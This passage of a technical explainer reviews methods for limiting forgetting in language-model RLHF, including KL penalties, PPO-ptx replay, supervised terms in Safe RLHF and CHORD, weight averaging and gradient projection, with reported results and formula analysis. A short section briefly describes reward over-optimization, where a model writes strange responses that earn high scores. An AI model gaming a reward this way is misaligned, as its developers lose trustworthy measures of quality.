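In a real model, every weight can affect both prompts and documents, so the example is useful only if something like the separation between $a$ and $b$ exists. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, provide some evidence that it does. They trained Qwen models on about 8,500 mathematics problems with GRPO. This relative of PPO scores several responses to the same problem against each other, so it needs no value model. During training, they tracked the usual divergence on responses and how far the model's probabilities for the problem statements had moved from their original values.

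The divergence on responses stayed nearly flat under a KL penalty, while the divergence on the problem statements rose steadily. The model receives these statements as input but never generates them during training, so they resemble pretraining documents in this respect. The divergence on responses can therefore stay low while the model's predictions of other text drift.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the penalty on responses with one on the problem statements, and gave more weight to problems that were typical under the original model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 14.3% before training, 27.4% after ordinary GRPO and 33.6% after their method. Because they made both changes together, the penalty may not account for the whole gain. They suggest that a 7B model's weights contain roughly independent directions, which could let training limit drift on the problem statements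 without interfering with learning the task. The benchmarks cover only mathematics, so the results don't show whether the drift damages unrelated skills.

The direction of the divergence also seems to matter. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until its score on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was about to decline. They then continued training with a KL penalty toward that checkpoint, setting β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

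After 100 steps of this continued training, a larger β had greatly reduced the divergence that the penalty measures. The divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the model has dropped something the reference does, had fallen much more slowly. The model could keep the penalty low by using a few of the reference's ways of solving a problem and abandoning the others.

Huang and colleagues stabilized training by adding one correct response from the reference model to each group of responses. Like the pretraining term, this trains the model on text it did not write, which counteracts the loss of old behaviour. But the added responses answer the training prompts, so the experiment does not test skills outside them.

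A KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower constraint that depends on whether a response is correct. In its experiments, this gave a good balance between keeping old capabilities and learning new ones. But the constraint applies only to responses, so it doesn't directly cover other kinds of text.

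### Why PPO-ptx still needs a KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues also varied β while using the pretraining term. Human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2, so the KL penalty still helped alongside the pretraining term.

In the two-weight example, the document term leaves $a$ at 1 and the KL on prompts at 1.00, almost as high as with no constraint. That is fine if the reward is accurate. If it isn't, a model can learn to write strange responses that get high scores while still predicting web pages perfectly well, and the pretraining term does nothing to stop it. Ouyang and colleagues included the KL penalty to limit this kind of over-optimization.

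*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) makes a similar argument for keeping a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning searches a huge space of possible outputs with little feedback, and the penalty helps prevent incoherent text, though it also limits how far the model can improve.

Zheng and colleagues give the strongest evidence for the penalty. When they trained a 7B Chinese model with basic PPO, the reward rose and the training loss looked stable, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The responses also became longer and more repetitive in form, which they call pattern collapse. They then compared several ways to constrain the model, all of which let training converge, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the next token uncertain) kept it stable for long. They recommended the KL penalty because a 10% change in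 one of the entropy bonus's settings made training fail. Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect.

They used a coefficient of 0.05 and contrast their result with Anthropic's RLHF work, which used 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. The two findings may be compatible because the coefficients differ by a factor of 50, although the scale of the rewards matters too.

Zheng and colleagues also found that RLHF could make responses much better while the measured divergence from the SFT model stayed almost at zero. This supports relying on the KL penalty, because if a good assistant needs to move so little from the SFT model, a strong penalty may reduce quality less than the drop in validation reward suggests. In their sweep, a weaker penalty gave higher reward and more divergence, but higher reward did not always mean better responses. The penalty can still be too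 strong, since a β of 2 did poorly in InstructGPT's human ratings.

But a small divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other skills. The same team added a pretraining loss to reduce the alignment tax, and its Chinese model scored lower on C-Eval after PPO without that loss. The near-zero divergence and the C-Eval scores may come from different runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

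### Whether divergence on the prompts predicts forgetting

Another finding seems to contradict the two-weight example. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models after several kinds of supervised and reinforcement training. The divergence between the trained model and the original, measured only on the new task, strongly predicted how much the model had forgotten on old tasks. Lambert reports an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and calls this surprising because the measurement uses no data from the old tasks.

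If this held for every kind of training, a KL penalty on the prompts should also protect skills elsewhere. There are two reasons to be cautious. In Lambert's account of the result, the divergence runs from the original model to the trained one, the opposite of the direction used in the KL penalty. Divergence in Lambert's direction is large when the trained model drops old behaviour. The result is also a correlation across training runs, whereas InstructGPT raised the penalty and checked whether the skills came back.

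Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that models tend to forget less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning mainly because they train on responses they have written themselves, not because of the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the current model regenerated the training responses at the start of each epoch. A developer may therefore see little forgetting with a small or zero β for reasons other than the penalty.

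The closest thing to a direct comparison of old data with a KL penalty comes from supervised fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested both methods, separately and together, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its replay data only approximates what the models saw in pretraining. Replay alone reduced forgetting by a factor of about three without hurting learning of the new task. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 brought the reduction to a factor of more than seven on average, also without hurting learning. A coefficient of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned the new task slightly less well. The best results came from combining old text with a small KL penalty, which is similar to what PPO-ptx does, but the coefficients can't be carried over to PPO, where the penalty is part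 of the reward.

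## Using demonstrations instead of pretraining text

Developers who don't have a model's pretraining data can add the same kind of loss on demonstrations. The supervised term takes the place of the pretraining term in the objective, and the reward and KL penalty stay as they were:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is a set of prompts $x$ with good responses $y$, often the same set that trained the SFT model.

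The pretraining term is computed on every token of a passage, while the supervised term is computed only on the response, given the prompt. The supervised term therefore protects the assistant's learned behaviour, such as answering a question instead of writing more questions, but it does little to stop the model from getting worse at predicting web pages or even the prompts.

Demonstrations also cover far less text than pretraining data, and training on them doesn't directly protect skills that no demonstration uses. Stanford's Alpaca dataset, a common choice, has 52,000 examples, or about 27 million tokens if each were 512 tokens long. A PPO-ptx run with InstructGPT's settings could use up to about 4 billion tokens of pretraining text.

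The supervised term can also work against the reward more directly than pretraining text does, because demonstrations and rewarded responses answer the same kinds of prompt. Suppose a prompt has two plausible responses. The model gives the demonstrated response with probability $q$, and the other response scores $d$ points higher. Leaving out the KL penalty, training maximizes

$$-d\,q + \gamma \log q$$

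which is highest at $q = \gamma/d$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, the model keeps giving the demonstrated response 10% of the time, although the reward model prefers the other one. If $\gamma$ is as large as $d$ or larger, the model always gives the demonstrated response and learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. There is no conflict when the demonstrated response is also the one with the higher reward, so the quality of the demonstrations matters a great deal.

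### Safe RLHF and the Alpaca data

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this substitute in a method that scores responses with two separate models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. PPO then raises the reward while a multiplier, $\lambda$, controls how much the cost counts. The multiplier grows when the language model's responses are too harmful on average and shrinks when they are safe enough.

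The team started from Alpaca-7B, which they reproduced by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca data. They had no access to LLaMA's pretraining data, so they computed the extra loss on the Alpaca data too. They ran three rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's model, and set $\gamma$ to 8, then 2, then 1.

They do not explain why they lowered the coefficient, but the setup suggests a reason. In the first round, the supervised term and the KL penalty have similar effects, because the reference model is Alpaca-7B, which was fine-tuned on the demonstrations. From the second round on, the reference is the previous round's model, which is already safer, while the demonstrations still reflect the model's behavior before any safety training. Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the team's evaluation prompts, many of which were written to provoke harm. A large coefficient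 on the supervised term might have undone some of the earlier progress.

The full update for the model's weights $\theta$, with learning rate $\eta$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}\nabla\big[\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big] - \eta\,\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{PTX}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ and $\mathcal{L}_C$ are PPO losses for the reward and the cost, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PTX}}$ is the supervised loss. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the combined weight of the reward and the cost at 1 however large the multiplier gets. The supervised term stays outside that division, so its weight relative to the other two does not change during a round.

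The final model gave harmful responses to 2.45% of the evaluation prompts. Its helpfulness rating from human judges rose by about 364 Elo points, which implies that they would prefer its responses to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time. The supervised term therefore did not stop the model from learning. There is no evidence that it prevented any loss of skill, because Dai and colleagues did not compare different values of $\gamma$ and evaluated their models on responses to prompts rather than on standard benchmarks. They list the use of Alpaca data in place of pretraining data as a limitation.

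### The missing logarithm

The supervised loss in *Safe RLHF* has a misprint that matters to anyone who implements it from the formula. It reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PTX}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

with the probability of the response where its logarithm should be. The formula for pretraining text has the same omission. The gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Without the logarithm, the gradient shrinks by that factor and the term does nothing.

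Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reuse most of this training procedure and include the logarithm in their printed loss. They also compute the loss on demonstrations because they lack pretraining data, and say it is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

They set $\gamma$ to 16, but this number is hard to compare with the earlier ones. In place of the changing multiplier, they use a fixed penalty of 20, which applies only when the average cost of a batch is above a threshold. They also drop the division by $1+\lambda$. The relative weight of the supervised term therefore jumps up and down during training:

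| Setting | Weight of supervised loss | Combined weight of reward and cost losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, first round | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Dai and colleagues, third round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pandit and colleagues, batch is safe enough | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Pandit and colleagues, batch is too harmful | 16 | 21 | 0.76 |

These ratios compare coefficients, not gradient sizes, which also depend on the scale of the scores. Still, the supervised term has about 20 times as much relative weight in a safe batch as in a harmful one. This may be sensible, since the demonstrations interfere less when the model most needs to change.

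Pandit and colleagues tested their new cost model and their fixed penalty separately and together on 200 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Human evaluators judged 57.0% of responses safe with the original method and 91.5% with both changes. The test measured safety, not whether the supervised term preserved other abilities.

### A version for images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take both images and text. They again lacked the pretraining data, and used 100,000 instructions made for such models. Demonstrations can include images, so they may suit these models better than ordinary text. A loss on web text would preserve the model's language skills but would not train it to describe images.

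The supervised term was meant to keep reinforcement learning from harming the model's performance on generation tasks. But training was highly unstable, and with the original rule for updating $\lambda$ it could collapse. Putting an upper limit on $\lambda$ solved this. Since the update rule includes the supervised term, the term apparently was not enough to prevent the collapses by itself.

With the limit in place, safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, based on GPT-4o's comparisons of responses. The ablations vary the amount of preference data and the starting value of $\lambda$, but not the supervised term. As in the two text-only studies, the method worked with the supervised term included, but the term's own contribution is unknown.

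### Learning from expert solutions

More recent work on reasoning models adds a supervised loss to reinforcement learning to teach new skills, whereas the pretraining term in PPO-ptx is meant to preserve old ones. Reasoning models are usually rewarded for reaching a correct answer, and with that reward alone they can learn only from solutions they find themselves. Training on solutions written by a stronger model can show them methods they would rarely try.

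The idea of combining given text with the model's own output is older than RLHF. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, mixes the two token by token during training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, apply the same principle to the loss. Their method, CHORD, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

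where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the GRPO loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on expert solutions. Both are averages per token. They left out the KL penalty because it could restrict the model's performance.

Dividing the loss by $1-\mu$ gives $\gamma = \mu/(1-\mu)$, so a $\mu$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 1, and a $\mu$ of 0.1 to a $\gamma$ of about 0.11. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and then switching to reinforcement learning is a special case in which $\mu$ goes from 1 to 0 in a single step.

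The team wanted to avoid that sudden switch because of what happened when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell, rose above its starting level, then slipped a little. They attribute the first drop to DeepSeek-R1's very different style, which disrupted how the model already solved problems, and the last one to overfitting on a limited set of solutions. A supervised term that reuses a small set of demonstrations for a long time might overfit in the same way.

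The first version of CHORD lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps and then keeps it there, so $\gamma$ falls from 9 to about 0.05. In the earlier example with two responses and a reward gap of 1, the model would start by always copying the expert and end by copying it about 5% of the time.

The team also tried constant values of $\mu$ (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5), and all did worse than the falling schedule. The smallest did the least harm but did not clearly improve on reinforcement learning alone. They suggest that a constant weight keeps pulling the model between two ways of reasoning, so it never settles on either. They also tried making $\mu$ depend on the average reward, so that the supervised loss would fade as the model improved. This worked but required a lot of tuning.

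### Weighting each token

Even with a falling $\mu$, the model took on the expert's long-winded style. Its mathematics solutions averaged 659 tokens before training and 6,081 after, close to the 6,132 averaged by the expert, DeepSeek-R1. With plain GRPO instead, they averaged 1,423 after training.

The second version of CHORD gives each token of the expert's solution a weight that depends on the probability $p$ that the model currently assigns to it. Zhang and colleagues compared a weight of $p$ with their own choice, $p(1-p)$. Importance sampling, a standard correction for learning from text that another model wrote, amounts here to a weight of $p$.

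| Probability of the expert's token | Plain supervised loss | Importance sampling | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The plain loss gives full weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. In the experiments it caused a sharp rise in entropy, a sign that the expert's text was disrupting what the model had learned. Importance sampling fixes this but keeps reinforcing tokens that are already nearly certain, and the model became overconfident and explored less. The weight $p(1-p)$ reduces the influence of both kinds of token, so the model learns mostly from tokens of intermediate probability.

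The misprinted loss in *Safe RLHF* would also amount to importance sampling if a program applied it to each token separately. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so removing the logarithm gives every token a weight of $p$. The model would still train with this mistake, so the error would be harder to notice than a term that does nothing.

With the $p(1-p)$ weights, a constant $\mu$ of 0.1 was enough, and solutions averaged 2,444 tokens.

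### How much the expert data helped

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning and 5,000 expert solutions to different problems. For tool use, where a model must call software functions correctly, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct on 5,000 tasks and 500 expert examples. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and BFCL tests tool use.

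| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | BFCL overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.66 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.54 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best supervised model, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

Both versions beat GRPO alone by about 5 to 10 points on the mathematics competitions, but only by 0.5 and 1.4 points on tool use. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a difference of 5 points is one or two problems. Both versions also beat supervised training followed by GRPO, but by only 1 to 4 points in mathematics. However, that baseline had an advantage because the team chose its supervised model by its score on the test set.

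They report that the method also beat GRPO alone on medical questions whose answers a program cannot check. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plain imitation of the expert tended to make performance collapse, while the version with token weights stayed stable. Methods that rely heavily on imitation could gain more from a weaker expert, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, because its responses were closer in style to those of the 3B model being trained.

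Other methods combine the two kinds of data differently. Zhang and colleagues describe three of them and reran the first two:

- LUFFY puts an expert's solution into the group of responses that GRPO compares, so the expert's text enters through the reinforcement learning loss. It scored 52.8 on AMC and 14.3 on AIME 2025.
- SASR alternates between supervised and reinforcement learning steps, and favours supervised steps when the model's outputs are unlike the expert's. It scored 54.0 and 11.1.
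- SRFT mixes expert solutions into the data and adds a supervised loss for each sample.

LUFFY had 20,000 samples in this comparison and 45,000 in its own paper, but its scores there were similar, at 50.9 and 14.8.

ARMOR uses the same mechanism as LUFFY, but its added solutions come from the reference model, so they help the model keep old methods rather than learn new ones.

### Why the settings don't transfer

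The best settings for learning from an expert could be bad for preserving skills. A falling weight makes sense for expert data, because the model needs the expert less as it improves, but skill loss during RLHF tends to build up over time. In InstructGPT's longer runs, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell below GPT-3's even though the pretraining term stayed at full strength. A term that faded after the first few hundred steps would probably preserve skills less well.

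The $p(1-p)$ weights have a similar problem. Suppose a model gives the correct next word of a French sentence a probability of 60%, and reinforcement learning on English prompts lowers this to 5%. The weight on that word falls from 0.24 to about 0.05, so the term weakens as the model loses the skill. A plain log-likelihood loss keeps the weight at 1, and its gradient usually grows as the word becomes less likely.

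CHORD used one expert solution for every four problems in mathematics and one for every ten tasks in tool use. InstructGPT used eight pretraining passages for every episode because it had to protect a wide range of skills, whereas CHORD was teaching one.

In the CHORD experiments' one test outside the training task, MMLU-Pro, the version with a falling $\mu$ scored 2.5 points below GRPO alone, while the version with token weights scored 10.4 points above it. Careless use of expert data can therefore leave a model with less general ability than reinforcement learning alone would. But GRPO alone raised the score from 24.7 to 45.8, so there was no drop on this test for a supervised term to prevent.

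## Weight averaging and other alternatives tested against data replay

The pretraining term is a form of experience replay, which limits forgetting by training on old data again while the model learns something new. Several other methods aim to limit forgetting without using old data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Yong Lin and colleagues compared replay with the simplest of these, averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Averaging did better on two of three groups of benchmarks, but the replay they tested differed from PPO-ptx in several important ways.

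### The experiments on OpenLLaMA-3B

The team chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, because it takes little compute to train and its pretraining data are public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then trained it with Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless responses. They measured forgetting relative to the model after the ShareGPT stage, using tests of common sense (multiple-choice questions from ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation.

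Most of the experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model writes 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the reward model selects the best response to each prompt. The model is then fine-tuned on the selected responses with the ordinary next-token loss. To test a remedy for forgetting, the team first ran this procedure until the reward levelled off and saved the selected responses. They then fine-tuned the starting model on those responses with the remedy added.

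During training, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily as the reward rose, while common sense scores first improved and then declined. A method can therefore score well on the benchmarks just because the model learned less from the reward. To account for this, the team ran each method at several strengths and plotted reward against benchmark scores. The better method is the one with higher benchmark scores at the same reward.

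They compared six methods that need no pretraining data:

- Early stopping keeps the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8 out of 10.
- A weight penalty makes it costly for the weights to move away from their starting values.
- LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights, which restricts the changes that training can make.
- Distillation penalizes differences between the model's outputs and those of the starting model.
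- Weight averaging combines the old and new weights after training.
- Stochastic moving averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training.

All six methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Weight averaging had a better tradeoff between the two than nearly all the others. The paper prints the weight and distillation penalties with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. The code presumably subtracts them.

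### How weight averaging works

If $\theta_0$ is the list of weights before RLHF and $\theta$ is the list after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For example, if a weight was 0.10 before RLHF and is 0.20 after it, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 sets it to 0.15. The method needs no old data because the old weights already contain the old skills. It is also easy to tune, since trying another $\alpha$ takes only a new average and another round of tests. Trying another pretraining coefficient takes a whole new training run.

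The earlier example with two invented weights helps explain why averaging can work. Responses to prompts depend mostly on $a$, documents depend only on $b$, and unconstrained training moves both from 0 to 1. Averaging sets both to $\alpha$.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Reward | Loss on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
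| Averaging, $\alpha = 0.67$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| KL penalty, weight 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Averaging, $\alpha = 0.17$ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Document term, weight 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 0.03 |

Going halfway gives 75% of the reward and only 25% of the increase in document loss, because the reward flattens out near its peak while the document loss grows with the square of the distance. Averaging beats the KL penalty here because it moves $a$ back no further than $b$, but the document term does much better than averaging because it can treat the two weights differently. If real models behaved like this example, replay should also have won Lin's comparison.

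Lin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which in their tests reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, this moves the weights only a fifth of the way from old to new, so it is surprising that the reward did not suffer. In the two-weight example, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 keeps 36% of the reward and 0.8 keeps 96%. Lin and colleagues may use $\alpha$ in their plots for the share of the old weights instead, so a developer should test both 0.2 and 0.8 in the formula.

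### Averaging some layers more than others

The team also tried averaging only the first eight of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers, which improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They explain this with a simplified model in which two networks solve their tasks using features that sometimes fail. If the tasks are similar and the networks rely on different features, the averaged network can use both sets, so it is less likely to fail. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging gives no improvement. Early layers handle things that most tasks share, such as the meanings of words, so they should benefit most.

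This led to a version with a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the network. An automatic search picks the three values that best preserve high-reward responses while keeping the mean $\alpha$ fixed. Splitting the network into more than three parts worked slightly worse, probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

The team also tested this version on two open 7B models that other developers had trained with DPO, using a mean $\alpha$ of 0.2:

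| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved slightly. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, so the larger gain amounts to about ten prompts.

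### The replay experiment

Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing randomly chosen pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 pretraining tokens per RLHF token. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

One sentence in the paper could give the impression that this comparison used PPO. But according to the appendix on implementation, the team tested remedies mainly with rejection sampling, and replay added pretraining text to the supervised loss. The experiment therefore differs from PPO-ptx in several ways:

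| | Replay on OpenLLaMA-3B | PPO-ptx in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the reward | Next-token loss on the best of 32 responses | PPO |
| Old text per unit of new data | 0.25 to 4 tokens per token | 8 passages per episode, or 16 tokens per token at maximum lengths |
| Separate coefficient | None, the amount of text sets the weight | 27.8 |
| Old text in the whole run | Up to 1.6 billion tokens | Up to about 4 billion tokens |

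Without a coefficient, the amount of text and its weight cannot be set separately. Four passages per episode were too few for InstructGPT, so the largest amount in Lin's test may also have been too small.

How the model learned from the reward may also have worsened forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* reports that training on a model's own fresh responses reduces forgetting, but here the starting model trained on a fixed set of responses that mostly came from later versions of itself.

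Lin and colleagues blame replay's results on the size of the pretraining set. They argue that the tiny share replayed may contain too little text relevant to some skills. They put that share at about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but their own figures, 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, work out to 0.13%.

This explanation is plausible for rare skills, such as translating French, but the share of pretraining data replayed is a poor guide to how well replay works. The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it covers. InstructGPT used at most about 1.4% of the roughly 300 billion tokens on which GPT-3 had trained, and PPO-ptx still recovered most of the loss on translation. Another possible reason is that performance on common-sense tasks peaked partway through training. A model whose weights lie between the old and new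 ones may land near that peak, whereas replay only tries to preserve the old model's predictions.

The experiment is evidence that weight averaging beats a modest amount of unweighted replay in supervised fine-tuning of one small model. It did not test PPO-ptx at InstructGPT's settings.

### The KL penalty in PPO

Weight averaging clearly beat the KL penalty in a comparison that used PPO, with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. As in InstructGPT's test, a larger penalty was only a partial remedy for forgetting.

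The coefficient range started at 0.05 because PPO was unstable below that. In more than 20 runs, smaller coefficients made the model collapse before it reached its best reward, suddenly refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. The team ran the final settings with three random seeds and kept the best models. They also developed a way to restart a collapsed run from three rounds earlier with a fresh value model. Replay might have helped here, since the pretraining term made InstructGPT's PPO more stable, but the team did not try it with PPO.

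*Retaining by Doing* found in its experiments that a model's divergence from its starting point did not always track how much it had forgotten, which is another reason not to rely on the KL divergence alone.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Gradient projection uses a small amount of old data to decide which changes to avoid. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply it to training models to refuse harmful requests. They compute the gradient of the loss on two small sets of general data, one about helpfulness and one about truthfulness. From these they construct a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two gradients. Each safety gradient $g$ then becomes

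$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

which removes the part of $g$ that lies along those directions. For a single direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient $g = (1, 2)$, the overlap is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$. Subtracting 2.2 times $u$ leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$. A small step in this direction doesn't change the loss on the general data, to a first approximation.

The approximation holds only near the current weights, so Sun and colleagues recompute the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning. The directions also have to match the skills being protected. Safety training with ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. With projection, the score was 1.94% using only the helpfulness direction and 3.17% using only the truthfulness direction.

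The team compared projection with weight averaging, LoRA and replay. The replay baseline mixed 10,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions and responses, with 10,000 safety examples. These are the Qwen results after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. WildChat and StrongReject measure safety, and IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better throughout.

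| Method | WildChat | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 16.00 | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 | – |
| No remedy | 65.80 | 95.53 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 51.94 | 33.98% |
| Weight averaging | 50.00 | 73.44 | 1.62 | 72.93 | 60.44 | 23.86% |
| LoRA | 69.85 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 64.79 | 29.39 | 26.32% |
| Replay | 35.20 | 73.16 | 3.49 | 70.86 | 56.93 | 18.99% |
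| Projection | 63.60 | 97.14 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 63.96 | 42.74% |

Projection kept nearly all the safety gains and restored IFEval scores almost completely. Replay lost much of the safety gains, and so did weight averaging, unlike in Lin's results.

The average gain is misleading. The published figure for training with no remedy matches the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, so a test with a low starting score has a large effect on the average. Projection beats training with no remedy by 8.8 points, and 7.5 of those points come from an increase on SimpleQA from 0.53 to 3.03, or from about one correct answer in 190 to one in 33. The restored IFEval score is better evidence for projection.

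Projection also took less time than replay. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. The replay samples were long, so they added about five tokens for each token of safety data.

Sun and colleagues mention PPO-ptx as an earlier replay method but do not run it, and none of their experiments uses PPO. Their baseline replays instructions instead of pretraining text, so it is closer to the supervised term. They acknowledge that they still need stronger baselines with matched compute.

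*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies projection to reinforcement learning. A layer multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. If a change $\Delta W$ gives zero when multiplied by the inputs that general text produces, the layer's output on that text stays the same. The method finds the directions of change that have this property and projects each policy gradient onto them. The paper presents this as a better alternative to the usual KL term and proves that a small enough step in the projected direction still improves the safety objective. The proof doesn't cover how much learning slows when the general data already use most directions.

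### Choosing the preference data

Another approach is to leave out the preference data that cause the most forgetting. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, studied DPO. They give each pair of a preferred and a rejected response three risk scores:

- The first is high when the starting model already strongly favours either response. If it favours the preferred one, there is little left to learn, and if it favours the other, the weights have to change a lot.
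- The second is high when the two responses differ greatly in length, because the length difference then dominates the update.
- The third is high when the pair shares much of its vocabulary with general benchmark data, which suggests that its updates will interfere with general skills.

To check the scores, they split the pairs into fifths by each score and trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. For the first score, training on the lowest fifth reduced the average on five general benchmarks by 0.08 points, and training on the highest fifth reduced it by 3.48. The second score also predicted forgetting, though less regularly. The third did not, but pairs that scored high on it taught the model less about human preferences.

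The final method adds the three scores and trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. These are the results on the harmlessness data with the same Llama model. The preference score is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

| Training data | General benchmarks | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All pairs | 71.44 | 53.92 |
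| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| Selected 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoids most of the forgetting. Selecting the pairs adds only 0.15 points on the general benchmarks, but nearly 4 on preferences. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the loss on general benchmarks was 1.49 points with all pairs, 0.70 with a random 5% and 0.13 with the selected 5%. Much of the alignment tax in these experiments therefore seems to come from the amount of training, which fits Lin's finding that forgetting grows as training continues.

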